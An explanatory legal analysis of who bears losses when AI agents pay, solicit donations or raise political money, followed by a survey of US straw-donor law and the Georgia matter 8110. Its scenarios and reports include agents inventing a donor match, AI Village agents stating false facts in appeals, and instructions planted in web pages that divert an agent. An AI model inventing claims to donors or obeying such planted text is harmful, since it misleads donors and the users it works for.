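A business would probably lose its money. If the bank had followed a reasonable security procedure, the business could avoid the loss by proving that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got access through its systems. A business whose AI agent sent the order will struggle to prove that. Its best protection is to put limits in writing with the bank, such as a list of approved recipients, because the bank must generally respect them. A limit set only in the AI agent's settings does not bind the bank, and a hidden instruction might cause the agent to ignore it.

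| Payment method | Who probably bears $2,000 for the wrong weekend | Who probably bears $2,000 sent to the fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's debit card or bank transfer | The traveller | The bank, if the fraudster counts as the person who initiated the transfer; otherwise the traveller |
| Consumer's credit card | The traveller, unless there is a valid claim against the airline | The card issuer or the merchant's side, with at most $50 left to the traveller |
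| Business bank transfer | The firm | The firm, if the bank followed a reasonable procedure and any written limits |

Requiring users to approve every purchase will probably stop some fraud, because they have a chance to spot a strange deposit. But a user who taps through a fraudulent payment has personally approved it, which makes it harder for them to argue that it was unauthorised under Regulation E.

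### What card networks and providers promise

Card networks go further than the law in cases of theft. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that their "zero liability" rules, subject to some conditions, relieve cardholders of even the $50. The bank that issued the card pays first, and can then use a chargeback to pass the loss to the merchant's bank and then to the merchant. The merchant can contest the chargeback with sufficient evidence that the cardholder authorised the transaction.

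AI agents make that evidence harder to produce, since the shop dealt only with software. Signed mandates could supply the missing evidence. Until merchants have some accepted form of proof, the firm expects many of them to block AI agents to avoid more chargebacks.

Zero liability does not cover the holiday booked for the wrong weekend, because the traveller authorised the payment. Forestell told Global News that Visa intends to handle disputes over AI agents' purchases as it handles others, by asking whether the consumer intended to buy and whether the merchant processed the order correctly. Both answers are yes for the holiday, and Forestell thinks Visa's approach might change for this kind of case. A chargeback would only move the loss to an airline that did nothing wrong.

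Visa's arrangement with OpenAI reduces the risk of fraud. Visa said in June that AI agents may use customers' cards only at merchants OpenAI has approved, which would stop the payment to the blog's author unless OpenAI had approved the fraudster by mistake. Axios reported that Visa would also handle chargebacks and refunds.

OpenAI's Wallet leaves disputes to the shop and the card issuer because customers buy directly from the businesses, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Wagman points out that existing card protections do not clearly settle who should bear the loss when a purchase was properly authorised and delivered but did not match the user's instructions.

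American Express has offered to bear some of those losses itself. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had announced protection for erroneous purchases by registered AI agents, along with a kit for developers. The errors could include buying the wrong item, size or colour, or buying from the wrong merchant, according to the Nilson Report (2026), a trade publication on payments. In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express worded the protection as something it would provide "in the future" and set out these conditions:

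- The customer paid with a US credit card that American Express issued.
- The AI agent was registered with American Express and used its developer kit.
- The AI agent sent American Express a record of the purchase intent that the customer had authenticated.
- The purchase departed from that record.
- The customer first tried to return the purchase, where a return was possible.

American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that resulted directly from the error. If the record showed the correct weekend, the traveller would have a strong claim for the $2,000, since the dates are easy to compare and the airline will not take the tickets back. A claim for the hotel 40 minutes from the beach would be harder, because American Express may refuse claims where the instruction was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. A request for a hotel within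 ten minutes of the beach would be safer than a request for one near the beach.

The protection could also turn out to be narrow for products that check with the user before paying. ChatGPT Wallet, the first product to integrate American Express's developer kit, asks the user to approve the items and total. If that approval is the authenticated record, a traveller who approves the wrong dates without noticing has a booking that matches the record. The protection would be more useful to someone who approved only the original instruction.

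### Who should pay?

A New York enforcement attorney argued at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a banking association and payments company, that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (November 2026). Under this rule, the traveller would recover the $2,000 from the provider, and the airline and the bank would stay out of the dispute.

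The rule is attractive when the instruction was clear, because the provider is usually the party best able to prevent such errors and absorb their cost. It works less well when the instruction was vague, because someone has to decide whether the software exceeded it. That is hard for a bank, which may see what an AI agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

Wagman proposes a more general principle, that losses should be assigned in advance to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The precedent is the card industry's move from magnetic stripes to chips. The networks made whichever party had not adopted chips bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave that party a strong reason to upgrade. Wagman adds that insurers can price a risk when it is clear who bears it.

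But identifying the cheapest preventer is hard, because the calculation has to include the value of not having to check. The traveller could have avoided the wrong weekend by reading the dates before the AI agent paid, which takes a few seconds and is less work than any engineering fix. If only that effort counted, the user would nearly always bear the loss, and nobody could safely delegate anything. A quick check is worthwhile for a nonrefundable $2,000 flight, but checking hundreds of small orders defeats the purpose of having an AI agent.

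The provider, though, decides when the software stops to ask the user. Wagman suggests that a user's instructions should include conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", and a provider could make that the default at little cost. If its AI agent bought nonrefundable tickets without asking, the provider would be the cheapest preventer. If the agent asked and the traveller approved the wrong dates, the traveller would be. Courts and card networks could check whether the agent asked as easily as whether a shop had a chip reader.

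People also stop reading prompts that appear too often. In TNW's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, Forestell imagines an AI agent offering to stop checking with someone who has approved a thousand purchases. A provider should not be able to escape liability by asking users to approve everything, so the rule would need to favour rare, specific prompts.

Others would let contracts decide who bears the loss. Card networks chose to offer zero liability, American Express chose to cover AI agents' errors, and companies can change such promises faster than legislatures can amend statutes. Desai and Riedl's confidence in card services and selling platforms also supports this approach. Even the shift to chip cards, Wagman's main precedent, came from the networks' own rules. The networks could impose similar rules on providers, since AI agents need the networks' tokens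 to pay by card.

Wagman objects that private standards handle liability poorly because each company drafting them wants another to bear the loss. Users, who bear the loss if no company does, mostly have no part in the drafting. American Express's promise also covers only its own US credit cards, and the company can change the terms at any time. Contracts seem a reasonable way to allocate losses on credit cards, where networks compete for customers and have power over merchants. They are a poor way to do so for debit cards and bank transfers, where the money has already left the user's account and the legal protection is weaker.

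So far, regulators have mostly studied the problem. Kaitlin Asrow, acting superintendent of the New York Department of Financial Services, signalled on 26 June 2026 that the department was working out how its long-standing consumer protections should apply to AI agents' purchases, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*. In August, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) urged the House Financial Services Committee to keep consumers protected as companies deploy the technology. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance in 2026, while state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach.

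The CFPB could change the result for consumers without new legislation by revising the comments on people who exceed their authority so that they no longer cover AI agents. But Regulations E and Z mainly govern banks and card issuers, so the change would move the traveller's $2,000 loss to the bank. The bank saw nothing wrong with the payment and could recover the money only if it had a contract with the provider or some other claim against it. Making the provider pay directly, as the New York attorney proposes, would require a different source of law.

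## Who is responsible when an AI agent asks people for money?

The charity, campaign or person for whom an AI agent raises money is usually responsible for what the agent tells donors, and whoever receives the money has further duties. However, the most serious penalties apply only if someone knew that an appeal was false, and when software writes and sends the appeal, people may not have known.

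Suppose a food bank needs $80,000 for a new kitchen. Its director gives an AI agent the mailing list and tells it to raise as much as it can by Friday. The agent emails supporters that an anonymous donor will match every gift up to a total of $40,000, but no such donor exists. The director never reads the emails, and 400 people give $100 each, reaching the limit.

Payment law does little to protect these donors because they approved the payments themselves and bought no goods or services to dispute. They have to rely on the laws on asking people for money.

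### The invented match

The false offer probably counts as the food bank's own statement. If the AI agent is a tool, the food bank used it to write to its supporters and is probably responsible for the message, much as Air Canada was responsible for what its chatbot told Jake Moffatt.

A donor who wants the money back has the simplest claim. Under the American Law Institute's summary of restitution law, people can undo a transfer they made because of a material misrepresentation, even if nobody meant to deceive them. The match was surely material, since it promised to double the effect of each gift. But few people sue over $100, so the more likely plaintiff is the state attorney general, who supervises charities. In many states the attorney general can act against a deceptive appeal without proving intent.

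Fraud is harder to prove. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the state alleged that fundraisers who kept 85 cents of each dollar had told donors that a significant share would go to Vietnam veterans. The US Supreme Court let the fraud case proceed, but stressed that a false statement alone is not enough. Under Illinois law, the state also had to show that the fundraisers knew the statement was false and meant to mislead. That would be hard to show against the food bank's director, who knew nothing about the match.

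An attorney general could answer that fraud also includes recklessness, such as stating something with more confidence than one has. A director who knows that AI models invent facts, and still lets one write to hundreds of people without reading the messages, arguably does that. But recklessness normally concerns a statement the speaker knows about, so a court might find the director careless rather than reckless. The food bank would then have to refund gifts and perhaps pay a civil penalty.

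The director's position changes once they learn the truth. Suppose $25,000 has arrived by Wednesday, when a supporter's reply mentions the anonymous donor. If the director lets the emails continue and another $15,000 comes in, the food bank will have obtained that $15,000 through a statement it knew was false. Keeping the earlier $25,000 without telling the donors is also risky, because it looks like ratification. The safer course is to stop the appeal, tell all 400 donors and offer refunds. Persuading a real donor to put up $40,000 would probably satisfy most of them, though the original emails would still have been false.

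Other changes to the facts bring in other people.

| Change to the facts | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|
| The director made up the match and told the AI agent to announce it | The director and the food bank, for deliberate fraud |
| The provider's fundraising software adds a matching offer to appeals by default | The provider as well as the food bank, because the provider chose the words |
| A fraudster planted the offer in a web page that the AI agent read | The fraudster, though donors could still ask the food bank for refunds |
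| A real donor promised the match and later withdrew | Perhaps nobody, if the food bank stopped the appeal and told donors promptly |

### Registering to ask

About 40 states require charities to register before they ask residents for money, usually with exemptions for religious bodies and very small charities. Registration gives officials a name, an address and financial reports. Under the Charleston Principles, guidelines that state charity officials issued in 2001, a charity based elsewhere generally has to register in a state if it targets people there, for example by email. If a food bank that had only mailed letters within its own county told an AI agent to find new donors, the agent could write to people in 30 states in an afternoon, and the food bank would be responsible for any registrations it lacked.

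States put separate duties on people whom charities pay to ask for donations. A professional solicitor typically has to register, post a bond and file its charity contract with the state. A consultant who plans a campaign but never contacts donors or handles gifts has lighter duties. States adopted these rules because some solicitors kept most of the money they raised. If software is only a tool, a food bank that replaces its telephone solicitors with an AI agent is soliciting for itself, so no one has to post a bond or file a contract.

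A state could argue that the AI agent's provider is now the solicitor, since it is a company that charges a fee and its system contacts donors. This argument is unconvincing if the company sells the same subscription to people who want help booking restaurants. It is much stronger if the company chooses whom to contact, writes the appeals and keeps 15% of the gifts. That company does what a solicitor does, and it is hard to see why using software instead of human callers should exempt it.

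### Holding the gifts

A charity that asks for money for a particular purpose has to spend it on that purpose. The attorney general can enforce this duty, but donors often cannot. The duty applies whether a person or an AI agent stated the purpose, so an agent can commit its user to projects that nobody planned. If the agent had told 50 of the supporters that their gifts would buy a refrigerated van, the food bank would have $5,000 that it could not simply spend on the kitchen.

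The invented match also leaves the food bank with only $40,000 for a kitchen that costs $80,000. If the food bank cannot find the rest, it may have to return the gifts or ask a court to let it use the money for a similar purpose.

If a volunteer with no connection to the food bank sets up the AI agent and has the gifts paid into a personal account, the volunteer is holding money meant for someone else and must pass it on. Someone who does this as a business may also need a money transmitter licence, which nearly every state requires of businesses that take money from one person to send to another. Running such a business without a required state licence is a federal crime, even if the operator did not know about the requirement. A charity that collects for its own work is not transmitting money. A user can avoid most of these problems by sending donors to an established platform that pays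 the charity.

### The AI agents that raised $1,984

AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI agents each have a computer and share a chat room, used platforms of this kind. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes how the project's first agents spent about two hours a day for 30 days in 2025 raising money for a charity they chose, Helen Keller International. One agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, set up a page on the donation site JustGiving, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release. In their closing appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, the agents reported raising $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from nine for the Malaria Consortium, against a combined goal of $7,000.

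Donors gave through JustGiving, so the AI agents did not hold the money. If an appeal had deceived someone, the natural defendant would have been the team that ran the experiment, because it gave the agents their goal and could have stopped them. The companies that trained the models would have been less directly responsible, because they had no part in the decision to raise money.

The agents did make things up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a thank-you email to donors and invented an address to send it to, Tekofsky reports. In 2026, when the project raised money for Doctors Without Borders, the agent gemini-3-1-pro posted an appeal that relied on a false figure for the previous year's total. It later explained in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* that it had taken $232 from one agent's page when the real total was $1,984. Like the invented match, the false total was plausible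 and gave readers a reason to donate. A charity that lets an AI agent write its appeals now has little excuse for failing to anticipate false claims.

The team took some precautions that year. *$320 Raised for MSF!* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) mentions a strict rule from the project's human administrators against unsolicited outreach. AI Village (2026) told donors on its fundraising page that gifts went directly to Doctors Without Borders through another platform, Every.org. The page showed $505 raised toward a $5,000 goal.

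### Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

It is less obvious who holds the money when software promotes something for people to buy. Lazar's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* (2024) describes Truth Terminal, a language model that the researcher Andy Ayrey trained and allowed to post on X. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October 2024 an unknown person created a crypto token called GOAT, inspired by a joke religion in the bot's posts. An X user invited the bot to share a wallet address to receive some tokens, and it did. It owned about 1.93 million tokens, worth just over $1 million when the price first reached 52 cents.

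People who bought GOAT on the market paid the sellers, not Truth Terminal. In a statement relayed by ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey said he managed the wallet that held the bot's own tokens. He also held 1.25 million tokens himself, then worth more than $800,000, which he said others had given him. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* reports that existing law treated the bot's assets as Ayrey's personal property. In a later post relayed by Odaily, he announced that a foundation has held the wallets since early 2025.

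Ayrey was therefore the person a disappointed buyer could most easily have sued. It is less clear how closely he controlled the bot's posts. Lazar describes a bot that could post freely, although Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports that he approved the posts. Ayrey told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selected among branches of the bot's output. On any of these accounts, he could have stopped an endorsement.

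A buyer would still have needed to show that Ayrey did something wrong, and enthusiasm for a joke token is not a false statement of fact. A better complaint would be that US consumer protection law generally expects people to disclose any payment for endorsing a product, and free tokens are arguably a payment. But the bot had accepted them in public. The token's creator might have been a better defendant but was anonymous.

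### Asking for political money

Federal election law also bans anyone from fraudulently claiming to act for a candidate or party in order to solicit contributions (52 U.S.C. § 30124). The same section forbids candidates and their legal agents from posing as a rival campaign in ways that damage it.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, issued guidance on AI in September 2024. According to the FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority*, the section of the law on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology is used, including AI-assisted media and forged signatures. The guidance does not bind the Commission or the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) recounts that the Commission declined to write new rules on AI at the meeting where it issued the guidance,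 and that its discussion suggested most commissioners thought they lacked the power to issue broader rules.

Section 30124 covers only a fundraiser's claims about whom it represents. If the AI agent that invented the match had been working for a Senate candidate, it would have told the truth about whom it represented, and the section would not apply. Federal wire fraud law might apply, but it requires intent. Even a real match would have been illegal, because one person could give a candidate only $3,500 per election in 2026.

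The FEC's guidance settles the case of a swindler who uses an AI agent to pose as a campaign. A harder case is a user who asks an agent to raise money for causes the user supports, without mentioning any campaign, and the agent introduces itself as a candidate's team without being told to. Donors are misled in the way the section is meant to prevent, but the section covers a person who "fraudulently" misrepresents, and the user did not know about the misrepresentation. The guidance does not address whose intent counts in this case.

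Groups that raise political money must also register. A committee independent of any candidate, company or union must do so within 10 days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a calendar year, according to the FEC's *Registering as a nonconnected PAC*. The form names a treasurer, who must sign it, according to the FEC's *Committee Treasurers Brochure*. A committee without a treasurer may not accept contributions. AI agents could do most of a committee's work, but a person still has to serve as treasurer and answer for the filings.

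Software that can write to thousands of people in an hour could easily pass the threshold, and the 10 days run even if no one is tracking the total. The registration rule may not cover one user with 20 AI agents, because the statute defines this type of committee as a group of persons, and that user is probably not a group. If the user collects money and passes it on, that raises a separate issue under the ban on contributions in another person's name.

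Enforcement has been weak. The FEC needs four commissioners to act, and on 30 April 2026 Broussard was still asking the President and the Senate to fill seats (*Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, 2026). Without a quorum, the Commission cannot enforce the law, although it can take up violations later, according to Garrett (2025) of the Congressional Research Service. The Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, but it must prove that someone knowingly broke the law, which is the hardest thing to show when an AI agent wrote the appeal.

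### When is software a campaign's "agent"?

Federal candidates and their agents may not solicit "soft money", meaning money outside the federal limits. FEC regulations define an agent as "any person who has actual authority, either express or implied" to do certain things, such as soliciting funds. The FEC uses the same wording in its rules on coordinated spending between campaigns and outside groups.

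The definition leaves out people with only apparent authority. In the FEC's *Definitions of "Agent" for BCRA Regulations on Non-Federal Funds or Soft Money* (2006), the Commission explains that it did not want candidates to be liable for "a rogue or misguided volunteer". A federal court had accepted the definition in 2004 but found the reasons for it inadequate. The Commission kept the definition and added an argument, which the FEC's *Revised E&J for agent* (2006) summarises. It argued that apparent authority exists to compensate people who lose money by relying on someone's word, and that the soft money rules do not protect such people.

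Software cannot be an agent under this definition because it is not a person, but that does not free the campaign from responsibility. A candidate who uses a bot to ask for money is still asking for it, and the staff member or vendor who runs the bot is a person and may well have actual authority.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the bot exceeds its instructions. Suppose it suggests that a supporter give $50,000 to a friendly outside group, far more than the candidate may lawfully request. The candidate would not be liable if a volunteer had done this without permission. But if the bot is simply the candidate's instrument, the candidate made the request and would be liable. Campaigns will argue that this difference makes no sense, and the Commission's reasoning partly supports them, because the Commission wanted liability to depend on specific conduct by the candidate.

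But a campaign writes its bot's instructions and switches it on, so a sensible approach would ask what those instructions covered. A bot told to maximise donations, with no limits, had something close to implied authority to ask for $50,000. A bot told never to discuss outside groups looks more like the rogue volunteer, provided the campaign had tested whether it obeyed. The FEC has not ruled on this question.

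### Texting bots in the 2026 campaigns

Most campaign bots have so far asked for votes or opinions instead of money. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that a person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. One vendor, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, used such bots despite being "personally pretty against AI", according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). These bots work from material the campaign has approved. Mitchell (2026), in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*, describes another product that answers in the candidate's voice and passes sensitive exchanges to staff.

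None of these accounts describes money passing through a bot. If one of Parsi's bots had asked for a contribution, the money should have gone to his committee and its treasurer, and the committee would have been the first target of any complaint. The vendor would have been a plausible second target if its software had ignored the approved material.

In Wisconsin, a group called Defend Our Courts and the vendor Convos texted more than 1.1 million voters to support Chris Taylor's campaign for the state Supreme Court. More than 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor's campaign said it "can't control the activity of outside groups". If that is right, a voter with a complaint about the messages would have had to pursue Defend Our Courts or Convos. State law would apply because this was a state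 race.

Voters often cannot tell these senders apart. Javaid reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California have to disclose in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. That disclosure shows only that the sender is software. A voter in Ohio told Javaid that she had "no idea who's on the other side". Someone impersonating a campaign would break section 30124 by asking for money, but the text might look just like one from the real campaign.

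Conversations are also harder to police than mass emails. All 400 of the food bank's supporters received the same false offer, so one copy would prove it. A bot that holds 20,000 conversations may promise a match in only 30 of them. An investigator would need the transcripts, and the vendor may be the only one who has kept them. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win handles fundraising for progressive groups, told Javaid that false information from a chatbot was one reason the risks outweighed the benefits.

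## What does the ban on giving in another person's name prohibit?

Federal law forbids anyone from making a political contribution in another person's name. The ban covers a donor who types a false name on a donation form, and courts have held that it also covers a donor who pays friends to give under their own names. The law is less clear when money passes through an organisation that makes its own decisions, and members of the FEC have split over how the ban applies.

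Without the ban, donors could use other people's names to evade several campaign finance rules. The $3,500 limit on gifts to a candidate applies to each donor, so it works only if the records show who the donors are. Foreign nationals may not give at all. Corporations may not give to candidates, though they may fund super PACs, committees that can accept gifts of any size because they spend independently of candidates. Committees must also report the names of people who give them more than $200.

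The rules on tracing gifts now matter more because the Supreme Court removed another limit on 30 June. WGAU's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on party spending in federal elections* (2026) reports that parties may now spend any amount in coordination with candidates. A person could give a national party $44,300 a year in 2026, far more than a candidate could accept. If the donor earmarks that money for a particular candidate, the law treats it as a gift to that candidate. According to *Plaintiffs' Combined Reply in Support of Their Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), a filing in a lawsuit against the FEC, the Court left "vigilant enforcement" of the earmarking rules as one of the few remaining protections against corruption.

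### Who has to know?

The ban is in section 30122 of title 52 of the US Code. No person may:

- make a contribution in the name of another person
- knowingly permit someone to use their name for such a contribution
- knowingly accept a contribution that one person made in another's name

The word "knowingly" protects people who did not know someone was using their name, and campaigns that took the money in good faith. A campaign treasurer who later discovers the true source must still refund the money within 30 days.

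The giver's state of mind matters even though the rule for givers does not contain the word "knowingly." The statute defines a contribution as something a person gives "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election, so someone with no such purpose has arguably not made a contribution.

### False names, straw donors and lawful conduits

Suppose a restaurant owner has already given a Senate candidate the maximum for the general election and wants to give another $14,000. The owner could make four online donations of $3,500 in the names of four employees, or give each employee $3,500 to donate.

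The FEC's *Memorandum in Support of Partial Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls these "false name" and "straw donor" contributions. In a false-name contribution, the owner deals directly with the campaign and lies about who is giving. Employees who don't know about it have done nothing wrong. In a straw-donor contribution, each employee is a conduit, through whom the owner's money reaches the campaign. Employees who knowingly lend their names to the arrangement also break the law.

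Conduits can also be lawful. If the four employees want to give their own money, the owner can collect their cheques and send them to the campaign, but must tell both the FEC and the campaign who gave the money and whom it was for. Online platforms such as ActBlue, which raises money for Democrats, and WinRed, its Republican counterpart, forward earmarked gifts in this way on a very large scale.

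An earmarked gift counts against the original donor's limit, and also against the conduit's limit if the conduit has a say in which candidate receives the money. A straw-donor scheme is therefore illegal because it conceals who supplied the money, not because it uses an intermediary.

### Paying other people to give

The text of section 30122 does not mention straw donors. Prosecutors charged Pierce O'Donnell, a Los Angeles lawyer, with asking employees and relatives to donate to a presidential campaign and covering the cost. He argued that the ban applied only to false names, and that nobody had contributed in the name of another because his donors were real people who had given under their own names.

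In *United States v. O'Donnell* (2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument. It held that the ban "unambiguously applies" to a person who solicits others to donate in their own names and either advances them the money or promises to repay them and then does so. The violation is complete when the contribution reaches the campaign, even if the repayment comes later. The Seventh Circuit read the ban the same way in *United States v. Boender* (2011), a case about a Chicago property developer who reimbursed other people's gifts to a congressional candidate.

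In *United States v. Whittemore* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of Harvey Whittemore, a Nevada lobbyist who gave money to relatives and employees. Most of them passed it to Senator Harry Reid's campaign within a day. Whittemore said these were unconditional gifts, so the recipients had donated their own money. But a gift with no formal conditions can still be a conduit contribution if the recipient donates at the giver's suggestion.

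The restaurant owner therefore could not avoid the ban by calling the $3,500 a bonus and mentioning that the candidate could use some help. But the origin of the money does not by itself determine the true source of a contribution, which is the person whose money it was and who decided to give it. If a parent gives a daughter $10,000 for her birthday and she decides to send $500 of it to a campaign, the contribution is the daughter's.

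### The test in matter 7464

In July 2023, three Republican commissioners drew a test from these cases while explaining their votes in matter 7464, which concerned a company called LZP. On their reading, a person makes a contribution in another's name when they knowingly do two things:

1. solicit someone to contribute to a federal candidate or political committee in that person's own name
2. advance the money, or promise to reimburse the contribution and then do so

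The test describes the owner's straw-donor scheme well, but it is too narrow as a general definition. The owner solicits nobody in the false-name scheme, yet the FEC's regulation lists that scheme as a violation. The test also adds "knowingly" to the one prohibition that does not contain the word.

The solicitation requirement would also leave out some people who fund straw-donor schemes. *Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), from the same lawsuit as the FEC's memorandum, describes *United States v. Hsia* (1999), in which a fundraiser recruited both the people who lent their names and those who supplied the money. An appeals court reinstated the charge over that scheme. The people who supplied the money had not solicited anyone, so the commissioners' test, as worded, would not cover them.

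A statement by three of the six commissioners does not bind courts or later commissioners. But three commissioners who agree with it can still block an investigation, because the FEC needs four votes to open one.

### Does helping count?

For years the FEC also had a regulation against knowingly helping someone make a contribution in another person's name. It relied on that rule when it sued John Swallow, a former attorney general of Utah, accusing him of helping a businessman, Jeremy Johnson, channel money to federal candidates through straw donors.

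In *FEC v. Swallow* (2018), a federal court in Utah ruled for Swallow. Section 30122 covers making, permitting and accepting a contribution in another person's name. The court held that the FEC could not extend the ban by regulation to helping someone make such a contribution, because only Congress could do that.

A restaurant bookkeeper who listed the employees and prepared the cheques would therefore have a good defence against a civil claim by the FEC. But the decision does not bind courts elsewhere. It also gives little protection in a criminal case, because a separate federal statute punishes people who aid someone else's crime. Prosecutors would have to show that the bookkeeper meant to help the owner break the law.

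### Five million dollars in Georgia

The ban is fairly easy to apply to a person who pays four employees, but much harder to apply when the intermediaries are organisations that raise and spend money for their own purposes. The leading current dispute is over matter 8110, in which two Georgia voters, the Reverend David Lewicki and Vladimir Shklovsky, complained to the FEC about money spent on the state's 2020 Senate elections.

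The voters say that an unknown donor gave $5 million to American Coalition for Conservative Policies (ACCP), a nonprofit that began in March 2020. Some of the money then passed through two other new nonprofits, Policies, Solutions and Action for America (PSAA) and RightOn Issues, to three super PACs. Their motion traces these transfers, all in 2020:

| Date | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
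| Probably by 16 July | Unknown donor | ACCP | $5 million |
| Not known | ACCP | PSAA | $3.1 million |
| Not known | ACCP | RightOn Issues | $1.8 million |
| 16 July | PSAA | Georgia United Victory (super PAC) | $1 million |
| A little over a month later | PSAA | Georgia United Victory | $475,000 |
| Not known | PSAA | RightOn Issues | $1.5 million |
| 21 September | RightOn Issues | Georgia United Victory | $1 million |
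| 21 September | RightOn Issues | Georgia Action Fund (super PAC) | $200,000 |
| 23 September | RightOn Issues | RightOn Time (super PAC) | $120,000 |

By this account, about $2.8 million reached the super PACs, which named only PSAA and RightOn Issues as the sources. The voters believe RightOn Issues itself spent roughly another $2 million on the Senate elections.

They also point out that PSAA gave the super PAC 48.57% of what it spent that year. An organisation that devotes most of its spending to elections may have to register as a political committee and name its donors, and PSAA stayed just below that level.

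The FEC's lawyers recommended an investigation in May 2024. They noted that the nonprofits were new, did little except pass money on, and passed some of it on within days. But they did not recommend a claim against ACCP for lending its name, because no super PAC had reported ACCP as a donor. If they were right, an organisation in the middle of a chain can escape liability for lending its name because nobody reports it as a donor.

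On 25 June 2024 the commissioners split three to three along party lines over whether to investigate. A motion to dismiss the complaint also tied. On 3 July all six voted to close the file, and the three Republicans later published their reasons. They wanted credible evidence that the contributors had acted "at the direction of another", and called this "evidence of control". They stressed that nobody knew whether ACCP had paid RightOn Issues before or after RightOn Issues gave to the super PACs. RightOn Issues had also raised more than $2 million from other sources, which suggested to them that it was more than a channel for one donor's money.

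### Must the source control the conduit?

The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) sued the FEC on the voters' behalf in August 2024, in *Lewicki v. FEC*. In their May 2026 motion, the voters argue that the three commissioners invented a requirement of control. O'Donnell's relatives could have refused him, and Whittemore's recipients acted on a suggestion. The FEC's earmarking regulation likewise covers indirect or implied instructions. In 2017 the FEC settled with the American Conservative Union, a large and long-established organisation, over its part in a conduit contribution.

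In its June memorandum, the FEC says the commissioners never required control and were only asking for evidence that a donor had directed the money in some way. It does not defend a control requirement, and it accepts that an independent organisation can be a conduit. The FEC (2026) kept to this position in its last brief, in August.

The two sides are therefore closer on the law than the dispute suggests. Both accept that the source must have prompted the gift in some way, and that a conduit may exercise its own judgment. They differ mainly over how much evidence a complaint needs before the FEC will investigate. That threshold will matter for gifts that an AI agent chooses, since a user's instruction may be no more specific than a suggestion.

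The voters quote the FEC as defining the true source as anyone who had "some significant participation" in a scheme to make a contribution. The passage is weaker support than it seems, because the FEC wrote it in 1989 to explain its rule against helping, a rule the Utah court later rejected.

The evidence about PSAA is harder for the commissioners to dismiss. PSAA told the tax authorities that it had no assets on 13 July 2020, and three days later it gave a super PAC $1 million. The voters note that the commissioners' statement did not discuss PSAA's gifts to the super PAC. Even so, nobody outside the scheme knows what the original donor told ACCP. The donor might have asked for help in the Georgia elections, or might have supported the group's general aims and left the rest to its staff. If the donor left the rest to the staff, the donor would probably not be the true source of the contributions.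 An investigation is the obvious way to find out, which is a good reason not to demand proof of the donor's instructions before opening one.

The court has not yet decided whether the commissioners misread the ban. According to CREW, on 30 September 2026 the court refused to dismiss a separate claim that they had demanded too much before finding "reason to believe" a violation had occurred. The FEC's page on the case lists no later ruling.

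If the voters win, the court can give the FEC 30 days to comply with its ruling. If the FEC doesn't, the voters may be able to sue the alleged violators themselves. But the FEC's memorandum puts the end of the five-year period for punishing these transfers in 2025, so a ruling may matter more for future donors than for the one who gave the $5 million.

### Penalties and the votes to impose them

The penalties for straw donations are heavier than for most campaign finance violations. If the restaurant owner broke the law knowingly and wilfully, the civil penalty for the $14,000 would be between $42,000 (three times the amount) and $140,000 (ten times). Without proof of wilfulness, the maximum is the amount of the contributions or a fixed sum that rises with inflation, whichever is greater.

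The Justice Department can also prosecute wilful violations. The owner could face up to two years in prison because the total for the calendar year is more than $10,000. If the total were $25,000 or more, the maximum would be five years.

The FEC cannot impose a civil penalty on someone who refuses to settle. At least four commissioners must first find reason to believe that someone broke the law, which normally opens an investigation. Four must then find probable cause, after which the FEC must try to reach a settlement. If that fails, four must vote to sue, and a federal judge decides the case afresh.

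No party may hold more than three of the six seats, so even a full Commission needs votes from both parties. In a report cited in the voters' motion, Democratic staff on a House committee counted two dozen recommendations by the FEC's lawyers to investigate secretly funded election spending since 2010, of which the Commission acted on five.

The FEC has been unable to hold any of these votes since it lost its quorum on 1 May 2025. In April 2026 the FEC (2026) told a court that it could not authorise defending a new lawsuit. It has continued to defend *Lewicki*, which began while it still had a quorum.

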